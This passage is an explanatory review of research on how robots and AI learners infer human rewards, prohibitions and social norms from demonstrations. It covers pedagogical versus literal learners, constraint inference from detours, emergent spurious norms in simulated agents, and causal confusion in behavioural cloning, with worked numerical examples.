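If someone crosses only white tiles, an observer can't tell whether she was avoiding the orange ones or just didn't need them. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes that left many such ambiguities. People who were showing took extra steps to resolve them. They walked over a wider variety of safe colours, and 87% of their moves after first reaching a coloured tile were on coloured tiles, against 82% for the doers. They also returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average,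 against 0.10 for the doers. Extra steps carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same number of points, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people would give up in order to teach.

Ho and colleagues then fed the paths to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, which assumes every demonstrator is just doing the task. It recovered the true reward function better from showing than from doing, both with people's paths and with the model's. The algorithm treated the loops in the paths as evidence that the tiles were safe, so it can go straight to the goal, whereas a learner that copied movements would have picked up the pointless loops.

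### Paperclips and staples

The people who were showing had a reason to teach because they shared in their partner's winnings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models that arrangement as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot aims to maximise the human's reward, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch her coffee rather than want coffee itself. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both can increase the shared reward.

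In their example, the human first makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot works alone. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and each staple 0.51. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this would infer that she prefers staples, without knowing how strongly, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own turn is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

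More generally, she should make one of each whenever 1 + 50 is worth more to her than 2 + 90 of the item she prefers, which is true if a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. So even when the robot assumes it is watching an expert simply do her best at the task, she can sometimes teach it better by doing something else. The robot ends up with a slightly false belief about her preferences but still makes the right supplies.

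They tested the idea in simulations with 500 random reward functions on a grid. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was and little else. An instructive demonstrator also visited the other rewarding areas, and the robot then lost less reward when it acted alone. The instructive demonstrator taught best when the robot expected her choices to be moderately noisy, meaning somewhat random. If the robot expects completely random behaviour, it learns nothing from her demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many reward functions predict the same path, so she has no way to show the robot which one is correct.

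Larger versions of the game take a lot of computation to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method. In its solutions, the human teaches through her actions, the robot interprets them as teaching, and she gets more reward as a result.

### Two ways to misread a demonstrator

In those solutions the two players understand each other, but a real robot may not know whether somebody is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the robot guesses wrong. A literal learner assumes the demonstrator is just doing the task, while a pragmatic learner, which they call pedagogic, assumes she is teaching.

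In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed and both routes are equally good, a doer takes the grass half the time, while a teacher always takes it, to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is a doer, raises that probability to 2/3. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is a teacher, raises it to 1, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

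A pragmatic robot watching someone who is just doing the task therefore mistakes an accident of her route for a prohibition. The people who wrongly believed that a teacher had chosen their widgets made a similar error. A literal robot watching a teacher misses information she meant to convey, but it still favors the right reward, just less confidently than it could.

Milli and Dragan proved that the payoffs of the four possible pairs always come in this order:

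teacher and pragmatic learner ≥ teacher and literal learner ≥ doer and literal learner ≥ doer and pragmatic learner

The proof has three steps. The first inequality holds because the pragmatic learner is by definition the best partner for the teacher. The second holds because the teacher, also by definition, does at least as well with a literal learner as a doer would. The third holds because the literal learner is the best partner for the doer. The result applies to any game where the two players share a payoff, so in these games the pair does at least as well when the learner misses a teacher's signals as when it reads signals into a doer's behavior.

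They then tested both learners on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, a literal learner did significantly better with people who were showing than a pragmatic learner did with people who were just doing the task. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were showing, though the difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic learner should have done better there, as it did with simulated teachers.

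One reason is that people asked to teach don't always do so as the model predicts. The doer model better described 89.7% of the people in the doing group, but the teacher model better described only 70.0% of those in the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% followed the teacher model, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pragmatic learner was still ahead, so people must also depart from the model in other ways that reduce the literal learner's accuracy less.

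A model that predicts people better overall doesn't necessarily improve reward inference, which depends on how well the model handles ambiguous demonstrations. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic learner a model of people as a mixture of doing and teaching. It predicted people's paths much better, but the learner's inferences didn't improve. They show how this can happen with a small example that has two possible reward functions and nine demonstrations of three kinds. Two of the kinds each occur under only one reward function, so any learner can interpret them. The third kind is ambiguous and occurs three times, once under the first reward function and twice under the second. One model predicts the nine demonstrations four times as well as the other overall, but treats the ambiguous kind as equally likely under both reward functions. The other model is worse at predicting how often one of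 the unambiguous kinds occurs, but gets the two-to-one split right. The probability of inferring the correct reward function for all nine demonstrations is 0.125 with the better predictor and 0.148 with the worse one (4/27, though the paper prints an extra factor of 2/3).

### When a literal learner can't hear

Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer to build a literal learner, and it does have the better worst case in their ranking. But a designer can choose only the robot, not who uses it, so the designer needs to know how much is lost by picking the wrong robot for a given person. The ranking isn't enough to tell which of the two losses is larger.

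Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a game in which a literal robot does badly however clear the human tries to be. The game starts with a stack of two blocks. The human adds one block, then the robot adds another. One target shape has both new blocks at the side. The other, the mixed shape, has one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

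 The human knows which shape she wants, and the robot starts with a probability *b* that she wants both blocks at the side.

If she does, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the mixed shape, she could start with either block, so a literal robot expects her to start at the side half the time. When it sees a block go there, its probability for the side-only shape becomes

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) / 2) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

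If *b* is less than 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. Starting on top would have misled it further. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the robot gets no closer to the truth even if it assumes she is perfectly rational.

A pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted the mixed shape would have started on top, because nobody who wanted the side-only shape would start there. A first block at the side must then mean that the person wants the side-only shape. If the players are perfectly rational, the robot is certain of this after one move. Somebody who wants the mixed shape loses nothing by starting on top, because the shape comes out the same in either order. They argue that this responsiveness is valuable even if the robot's model of people is wrong, because it lets a person steer the robot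 whatever it believed beforehand, which is what they mean by "corrigible".

But the benefit depends on the person knowing the code. Someone who wants the mixed shape and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. The paper reports calculations and no tests with people, but its game is simple enough to work out how often each pairing of person and robot would make this mistake.

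| Initial probability of the side-only shape | Literal robot, any human | Pragmatic robot, human who signals | Pragmatic robot, human who doesn't | Share of signallers at which the robots do equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0% | 47.5% | 89% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0% | 35% | 14% |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds in every row, but the better choice of robot varies between rows. When the side-only shape is rare, the pragmatic robot is the worse choice unless nearly everyone signals. When the shape's probability is 0.30, choosing the literal robot for someone who signals adds 30 percentage points of failures, while choosing the pragmatic one for someone who doesn't adds only 5. So a designer needs to know how common teaching is and how often people want the thing a literal robot can't recognise.

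### Simulated teachers and 100 demonstrations

Learners can also benefit from clearer demonstrations without knowing whether the demonstrator is trying to teach. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained two simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner, to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. Suppose the red and green blocks are together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. The teacher can make this goal clear by moving the green block to the blue one, whereas moving the blue block to the other two would leave it unclear whether it was meant to join the green block or the red one.

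The naive teacher learned only to reach the goals. The pedagogical teacher also got a reward during training whenever it could correctly guess its goal from its own movements. In 500 situations where one demonstration could serve two goals, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

The learners differed in a similar way. Both guessed that the teacher's goal was the one that would make their own policy produce the teacher's movements. The pragmatic learner also got a reward for making its own movements easy to interpret. It is not pragmatic in Milli and Dragan's sense, because it assumes nothing about whether the teacher is teaching. The table gives the share of goals each learner inferred and the share it reached after 100 demonstrations per goal, as well as the product of the two shares at each amount of training.

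| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 | Goals reached, 100 | Product, 100 | Product, 500 | Product, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the best pair scored four times as high as the worst. With 1,000, the gap nearly closed, which makes sense if many demonstrations can make up for the ambiguity in each one. Neither mismatched pair did worse than the naive teacher with the literal learner. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because a learner that never assumes it is being taught can't mistake ordinary task behavior for deliberate signals.

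"Few" is also relative here. No teacher-learner pair mastered all 35 goals with fewer than 100 demonstrations per goal, or 3,500 in total. The learner also practised by itself between demonstrations, and the teacher told it each time whether it had guessed the goal correctly. A newcomer watching a single refund gets no such feedback unless somebody stops to give it.

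## Inferring prohibitions from detours and shared habits

Inverse reinforcement learning explains people's actions by what they want. But many rules stop people from doing what they want, and the only visible sign of a rule may be that everyone takes a detour. A learner could add the rule to the reward function, for example as a penalty for walking on grass, or treat it as a constraint. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constraints are the more natural choice in cases like a self-driving car that mustn't hit pedestrians.

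### A penalty or a ban

Suppose a short cut across a lawn is worth 0.85 points more to a walker than the path round it. In the noisily rational model, with λ = 1, 70% of walkers would take it. For someone late for a train, the short cut might be worth 8 points more. The table gives the share of walkers who would cross under three assumptions.

| | Ordinary walker | Walker late for a train |
|---|---|---|
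| No rule | 70% | almost 100% |
| Crossing costs 5 points | 1.6% | 95% |
| Crossing is banned | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary walkers, like shop staff on a quiet day, do little to help a learner tell the ban from the penalty. Three of them are only 1.05 times as likely to all go round the grass under the ban as under the penalty, while a single late walker is 21 times as likely to go round. Even the late walker's detour lets a learner rule out only small penalties, because a 20-point penalty would keep late walkers off the grass too.

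The choice matters most when the learner applies the rule to a new task. If it has watched only ordinary walkers and settled on a 5-point penalty, it will cross the lawn as soon as it is in a hurry. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure in a driving simulator. The learners watched cars turn left and right at a junction, then had to drive straight on. Those that had learned a penalty usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and drove too close to other cars. They broke the rules much more often on the new task, and Lindner and colleagues think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

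Lindner and colleagues proved that a single penalty can't always explain the behavior of two people who share a constraint but want different things. Suppose a park lets each person cross the lawn one day in five. Crossing is worth 1 point to Ana and 3 to Ben, and both use their full allowance. If a penalty were the only thing holding Ana back, it would have to be exactly 1 point, since with less she would cross every day and with more she never would. For the same reason, Ben's would have to be exactly 3, so no single penalty fits both.

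Penalties may take less data to learn than constraints. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper limit on the data each approach needs, and the limit for constraints was higher by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That is a factor of 100 if γ is 0.9. But they also proved that a change in rewards can cancel out a learned penalty, whereas a learned constraint still applies wherever the old and new tasks overlap.

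Bans can also be too rigid. Someone who wouldn't cross the lawn to catch a train might still run across it to help a person who had collapsed. A learner that can represent only bans without exceptions would get that case wrong.

### The route nobody takes

Scobee and Sastry start with a known goal and work out which routes people should take if there are no hidden rules. They then look for likely routes that nobody took. The probability of a path under a set of constraints *C* is

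P(path | *C*) = exp(*R*(path)) / *Z*(*C*)

if *C* allows the path, and zero otherwise. *R* is the path's total reward, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over all the paths that *C* allows. The same formula without constraints is standard in reward inference, and recent work such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses it.

Adding a ban doesn't change the rewards of the observed paths, so it affects their probability only through *Z*(*C*). The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding anything a demonstrator did. If it removes a share *m* of the probability, *N* demonstrations become (1/(1 − *m*))^*N* times as likely.

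On the lawn, *m* is 0.7. One walker going round is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times, as likely under a ban as without one, and three walkers going round are 1/0.3³, or about 37 times, as likely. This is the multiplier from the refund example with a base rate of 0.3, but here the learner calculates the base rate from the walkers' goal. Scobee and Sastry assign all candidate constraints the same prior probability. With a prior of 0.05 for a ban on crossing, one walker going round would raise the probability to 0.15, and three would raise it to 0.66.

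The method is biased toward finding too many bans, and with nothing to limit it, it would ban everything that nobody was observed doing. Suppose the 30% of walkers who avoid the grass normally split between a paved path (25%) and a longer route past a pond (5%), and all three observed walkers take the paved path. Banning the grass makes the observations 37 times as likely. Banning the pond route as well makes them another 1.7 times as likely, although the simplest explanation for nobody taking it is that few people ever do.

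To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next would barely improve the fit. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gap between the routes the model predicts and the routes people took. The grass ban would shrink the gap by 1.20 and the pond ban by a further 0.18. In their main tests, they stopped when the improvement was 0.1 or less, so their method would add both bans. It would add them even after a single walker, because the measure depends on the proportion of walkers taking each route, not on how many there are.

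More walkers still help, because one of them may take the pond route and show that it's allowed. If the grass is banned and the pond route isn't, about one walker in six should go past the pond, and the chance that none of 20 would do so is under 3%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version with another safeguard, a penalty for each extra constraint, which works like a prior belief that there are few rules.

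Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found bans on a place, a move and a type of terrain, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so that move would have been rare even if it had been allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the learned constraints fitted the data closely, but many were false.

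They also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, after learning how people walked across the same space without it. The method detected the obstacle but marked only some of its squares, and it added three false constraints elsewhere.

### Wet grass

Scobee and Sastry count anything infeasible or prohibited as a constraint, which includes both rules, such as a speed limit, and physical obstacles, such as a weak engine. Both keep a car below a certain speed, but only the speed limit should concern someone with a faster car. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint-learning methods can also pick up the demonstrator's physical limits in a less obvious way. They learn to avoid every state from which failure is inevitable, and which states these are depends on the vehicle. A lorry has to brake long before a bicycle does,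 so a lorry that learned from cyclists would brake too late.

Unmodelled motives cause a similar problem. Suppose there is no ban on crossing the grass, but it has rained and only 10% of people want to cross. Three walkers go round. Without a ban, that would happen 73% of the time (0.9³), so it should multiply the odds of a ban by only 1.4. A learner that doesn't account for the rain still assumes 70% of people would cross without a ban, so it multiplies the odds by 37. With a prior of 0.2, the probability of a ban should be 0.26, but this learner puts it at 0.90. Watching ten more people on the same wet morning would make the error worse.

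There is no general way to avoid this from behaviour alone. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the learner already knows the rewards, and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour the rewards don't. But the rain changes the rewards, so a learner that is certain of them will attribute the resulting behaviour to a rule.

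A dry day or a walker in rubber boots would help. If anyone crosses, Scobee and Sastry's method drops the ban because, like the first refund calculation, it assumes that everyone complies. A single rule-breaker can therefore make the learner miss a real ban.

Lindner and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the rewards. It collects demonstrations from drivers with different aims and allows only mixtures of what those drivers did. If two ways of driving both stay within a set of average limits, a mixture of them does too, so the result is safe as long as the demonstrations were. This makes the method cautious. It needed around 200 demonstrations to drive well in the simulator, and when it couldn't find an acceptable plan, the car stood still before the junction. On the wet lawn, it would keep off the grass until it saw somebody cross. But people with different aims are more likely to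 include someone with a reason to cross, so watching a mixed group gives better evidence than watching one person many times.

### Apples, a dirty river and 68 possible rules

Oldenburg and Tan add a newcomer to such a group. Their agents act in a simulated world where each apple is worth 1 point and each action subtracts 0.01. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

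The newcomer knows that the others want apples, so when an agent passes up an apple it could easily get, the newcomer treats this as evidence of a shared norm. It can combine such evidence from everyone it watches.

A prohibition consists of an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that has an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, if the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 candidate norms and gave each a prior probability of 0.05. After each action, the newcomer used Bayes' rule to update every norm separately, based on how likely the action would be if that norm were the only one in force. It adopted a norm once the probability reached 0.95, which requires the odds to grow 361-fold. In the lawn example, that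 would take five walkers going around the lawn.

In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms while the newcomer watched for 300 steps. Precision is the share of the norms the newcomer adopted that were in force, and recall is the share of the norms in force that the newcomer adopted. The averages are over 13 runs.

| Steps watched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
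| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

The newcomer learned quickly compared with learners that have no explicit idea of norms, which have needed millions of steps. But by the end it had adopted roughly 13 norms, about nine of them false. When only one norm was in force, precision was 0.06. Precision also fell as the newcomer watched for longer, whereas more demonstrations had reduced the false constraints in Scobee and Sastry's grid.

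Oldenburg and Tan give two reasons for the false norms. The first is what they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so newcomers never saw anyone moving about while it was more than 55% dirty, and they concluded that moving then was forbidden. The second is that the candidate rules overlap. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is 30% dirty also obeys a rule to clean it at 40%. In a full Bayesian calculation, the second rule would gain no more support once the first had explained the cleaning, but this learner scored each rule separately. Some of the false norms are therefore harmless, because an agent following the stricter rule also obeys the looser one.

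The newcomer also missed a real norm. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average probability for this norm was only 0.4. It treated failed attempts as a sign that there was no obligation. A learner could avoid this mistake only by recognising that the farmers were trying to pay.

### How a false norm keeps going

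In a further experiment, the agents had limited lifespans, and a newcomer replaced each one that died. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when they lived for 600. Each obligation applied to just one role, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also redrew the set of norms they would follow, according to how probable they thought each norm was, so a cleaner could give up halfway to the river. Agents watching then saw less cleaning and had less reason to believe that the norm existed.

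The opposite happened when three learners started together with no established norms at all. Each sometimes tried out a norm it thought unlikely, and the others took this as evidence for it. Over time they came to agree on a set of norms, many of them useless. A ban on moving while the river was more than 55% dirty emerged in about 8 of the 13 runs, and a ban on moving while facing east in about 6. (The paper prints these rates as 0.61% and 0.46%, but they must be fractions.)

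This can happen because each agent assumes that the others already know the norms, when they are guessing too. On the lawn, Ana might go round because the grass is wet. Ben sees her and goes round the next day, when the grass is dry, in case there is a rule. Cara copies them both. A fourth person counts three independent detours and multiplies the odds of a ban by 37, though only Ana's was independent, and it had nothing to do with a rule. Once everybody goes round, nobody crosses the lawn and provides the counterexample that would correct the mistake.

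By then it may no longer be a mistake. If people all keep off the grass because they think they should, and object when someone doesn't, they have a convention, however it started. The newcomer is right that the detour is binding and wrong only about where the rule came from. The same loop could preserve an old convention that people would otherwise have dropped. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this worry about machines that learn norms from sources such as old children's stories.

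### Everything unseen is forbidden

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) accept many false rules from the start in exchange for safety. The first time their learner sees an action in a given situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If it later sees a different action in the same situation, it treats both as permitted. It treats anything it hasn't seen as forbidden unless someone tells it otherwise.

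They tested this in a simulated supermarket, where shoppers mustn't bump into people, block the exit or leave without paying. The learner watched 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets by a trained agent. It then reached the baskets almost every time from the start of its own training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. The learner that had watched the trips also broke no rules, but this depends on the demonstrator having broken none and on every action having a predictable result. If an accident put the learner somewhere no demonstrator had been, the demonstrations would not show it how to get out.

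The learner classified a single action as obligatory in 278 (80%) of the 349 positions where it might have to choose. These included turning north at particular floor tiles, which no shop requires. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their learner classifies as obligatory might just be the best one available. The demonstrations all came from one trained agent, which tended to make the same choice each time, so another 1,000 trips by that agent would probably have changed little. Trips by a second shopper with different habits would be much more informative, because they would help distinguish habits from obligations.

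Comparing different shoppers also lets the learner form broader rules. Scheutz and Little took two complete shopping trips, one to buy chicken and the other lettuce, found the places both shoppers had visited, and looked at what had changed between one shared place and the next. The routes and the food differed, so the resulting rules left them out and required only that a shopper get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave.

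Shoppers are obliged to pay, but they put things in the basket simply because they want them. The method can't distinguish the two because it doesn't take into account what shoppers want. Scobee and Sastry's starting point would help. If the learner is given the shoppers' goal of getting food, it needs no rule to explain why they pick it up. It does need a rule to explain why they pay, since paying costs them money when they already have the food in their hands.

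### The harmless berry

Even if a learner could identify every pointless rule, it might be unwise to drop them all. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that a pointless taboo could make a simulated group better off. These agents learned by trial and error, including by being punished, whereas the other learners in this section inferred rules from demonstrations. The result is therefore more about the value of having such a rule than about how to recognise one.

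Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent ate it, every berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to tell which one had caused the drop. Agents could also zap one another, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules. In the first, nothing was taboo. In the second, any agent that ate the poisonous berry looked a different colour to the others, and whoever zapped it gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third added the same taboo on a harmless berry. Each successful punishment still lowered the group's total by 20 points, so the extra taboo seemed only to waste points.

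The agents never learned to avoid the poison without taboos, but they did with the useful taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. They learned even faster with both taboos. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and groups with both taboos earned more than groups with only the useful one in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

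This happened because two taboos produced more offenders, which gave the agents more practice at spotting and catching them, a skill that worked for either berry. Reliable punishment then made it easier to learn which berries to avoid. In the groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker with both taboos (−0.39) and could have been chance. When the researchers tested each agent in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent, those trained with both taboos were quicker to punish and better at avoiding the poison.

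So a pointless rule can help a group while its members are still learning, if the group also has an important rule that individuals can't easily discover for themselves and enforcing one rule is good practice for enforcing the other. The simulation doesn't show that pointlessness itself helps. A second useful taboo might have given the agents just as much practice with less waste, but the researchers didn't test that, or a harmless taboo alone.

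Köster and colleagues also acknowledge that they built in much of the system. They chose the taboos, marked offenders without error and rewarded punishment generously, so the experiment can't explain why people began to punish rule-breakers or why real societies have so many arbitrary rules. They say that 12 agents per population is too few to represent a human society. Unlike these agents, children may enforce a game's rules on a puppet without being rewarded for it.

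A rule that looks pointless may also be worth following because it has a purpose nobody remembers. Many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, often without knowing that eating it unsoaked damages health over time. A newcomer who skipped the soaking would notice nothing wrong for a long time. Köster and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation in which arbitrary rules helped individuals judge whether their society enforced its rules at all.

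A single agent in the berry world gains 4 points by eating the harmless taboo berry and loses 35 if caught, so it should obey the taboo if the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11%. Because other berries are plentiful, it gives up less than 4 points by skipping this one, so an even smaller chance of punishment is enough to make obeying worthwhile.

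## Robots and driving programs that respond to the wrong feature

Treating an incidental feature as important is more serious in a machine that drives a car or carries coffee over a laptop than in an agent that loses little by avoiding a harmless berry. Many such machines learn by behavioural cloning, in which a program trains on recordings of an expert until it can predict the expert's actions from the camera and sensor data. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, cloning doesn't infer what the expert wants, so the program can use anything in the recordings that helps it predict.

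### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives what has become the standard example, a program that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts a while, the light is already on in most of the pictures where the driver is braking, and the program learns to brake when it sees the light. When the program drives, only its own braking can switch the light on, so it fails to start braking. With the dashboard covered in the recordings, the program has to rely on seeing a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

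The light predicts braking because both have the same cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a version in which a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light.

Engineers normally test a program on recordings held back from training, but the same driver made those too, so the light still goes with the braking and the test misses the problem. Suppose a recording has 1,000 pictures, including ten stops that last ten pictures each. A program that brakes whenever the light is on makes two mistakes per stop, one when the driver starts braking and one when she lets go, for a total of 20 mistakes, or 98% accuracy. A program that watches for pedestrians but sometimes misjudges the distance might make 50 mistakes, so the worse program gets the better score. Yet the worse program misses the start of every stop, so on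 the road, with no driver to brake first, it would never brake.

De Haan and colleagues used the brake light only as an illustration. In their experiments, they added the previous action to what the program could see in five simulated tasks. In the Atari game Pong, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The program that saw the number was better at predicting expert moves held back from training than the one that didn't, but it scored fewer points when it played.

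They also cite a study by Wang and colleagues of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A program that could see the car's recent path was better at predicting driving it hadn't been trained on than one that couldn't. But when it drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other program, and covered about half the distance. The recent path contains useful information about driving, so deleting it isn't ideal. Covering the dashboard works only if somebody already knows that the light is the problem.

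### Trial runs and questions for the expert

Each feature either influences the expert or doesn't, so *n* features give 2^*n* possible sets of causes, just as three features of a refund gave eight possible rules. To find the right set automatically, de Haan and colleagues first train one neural network to cover all of them. During training, they blank out a random set of features each time and tell the network which ones are missing. Afterwards they can choose any set and get a policy that uses only those features.

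The recordings can't show which policy is right, so the method needs new evidence, which can come from trial runs. In each run, the program picks a set of features, performs the task with them and records its total score. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the score, and the program favours the sets that look best when it chooses the next one. This avoids trying every set, which would be impractical in Pong, where 30 features give over a billion sets.

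The other source is the expert, whom the program asks what to do in the situations where its policies disagree most. For the car, the brake light might be lit on an empty road, or off with a pedestrian ahead. Such situations are rare in ordinary recordings, but the expert's answers about them would quickly show that the light doesn't matter.

On two simpler tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and making a simulated robot hop, the learner found the right features within tens of trial runs. A rival imitation method needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on the hopping task. Asking the expert also worked on both tasks, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. In Pong and one other Atari game, trial runs removed the harm done by the extra number. Asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games. De Haan and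 colleagues think this is because agreeing with an expert isn't quite the same as scoring well.

Trial runs need a score and a place where failure is safe, because some of the candidate policies will ignore pedestrians. The method also assumes that causes and irrelevant features are already separate in the input. When the researchers mixed the hill task's measurements together, the score fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after expert questions. Images also mix these features together, so for the Atari games the researchers first needed another network to split each picture into 30 or 50 features.

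*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests used simplified settings with a misleading feature added on purpose. Its own method deals only with programs that repeat the expert's previous action. Because the misleading feature is known in advance, the method can learn from the recordings alone.

Learning a reward function instead of copying actions doesn't remove the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study by Tien and colleagues in which robots learned rewards from people's choices between pairs of movements. On all three tasks, the learned rewards depended on the wrong features even after many comparisons. Demonstrations meant to teach reduced the amount of data needed but didn't prevent the mistake.

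### When no hypothesis fits

Unlike the driving program, which could detect the pedestrian, a robot may have no way to represent the feature a person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot represents three features: how efficiently it moves, how far the cup is from the table and how far the cup is from the laptop. If someone guides the arm away from her own body, none of these features is the reason. An ordinary Bayesian learner will still divide all its probability among the hypotheses it has, and may become very confident in a wrong one.

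Their solution is to estimate how well the hypotheses explain the person at all. The robot uses the noisily rational model from reward inference, written here with costs:

P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β × θ·Φ(path)) / Σ exp(−β × θ·Φ(path′))

Φ lists a path's total for each feature, θ gives each feature's weight, and θ·Φ is the path's cost. The sum covers the paths the person could have taken, which the researchers approximated with 1,500 examples. β corresponds to 1/λ in the earlier formula, so when β is zero, the person chooses at random.

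Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with θ. A high β fits best if some set of weights explains her path, and a β near zero fits best if none does, because the path then looks random whatever the weights. The robot keeps the size of θ fixed because changes in θ and β could otherwise cancel out, as with rewards and λ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has only two hypotheses, "stay near the table" and "avoid the laptop". Each hypothesis has an ideal path, with a penalty of 0 under that hypothesis and 1 under the other. The person takes a third path to protect her clothes, with a penalty of 1 under the table hypothesis and 0.5 under the laptop hypothesis. One robot fixes β at 3. Another starts with equal probabilities for β = 3 and β = 0.

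| Identical demonstrations | Belief in "avoid the laptop", β fixed | Belief in "avoid the laptop", β estimated | Probability that β is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 57% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 53% | 93% |

More demonstrations make the first robot surer of the wrong answer, while the second becomes surer that it doesn't understand.

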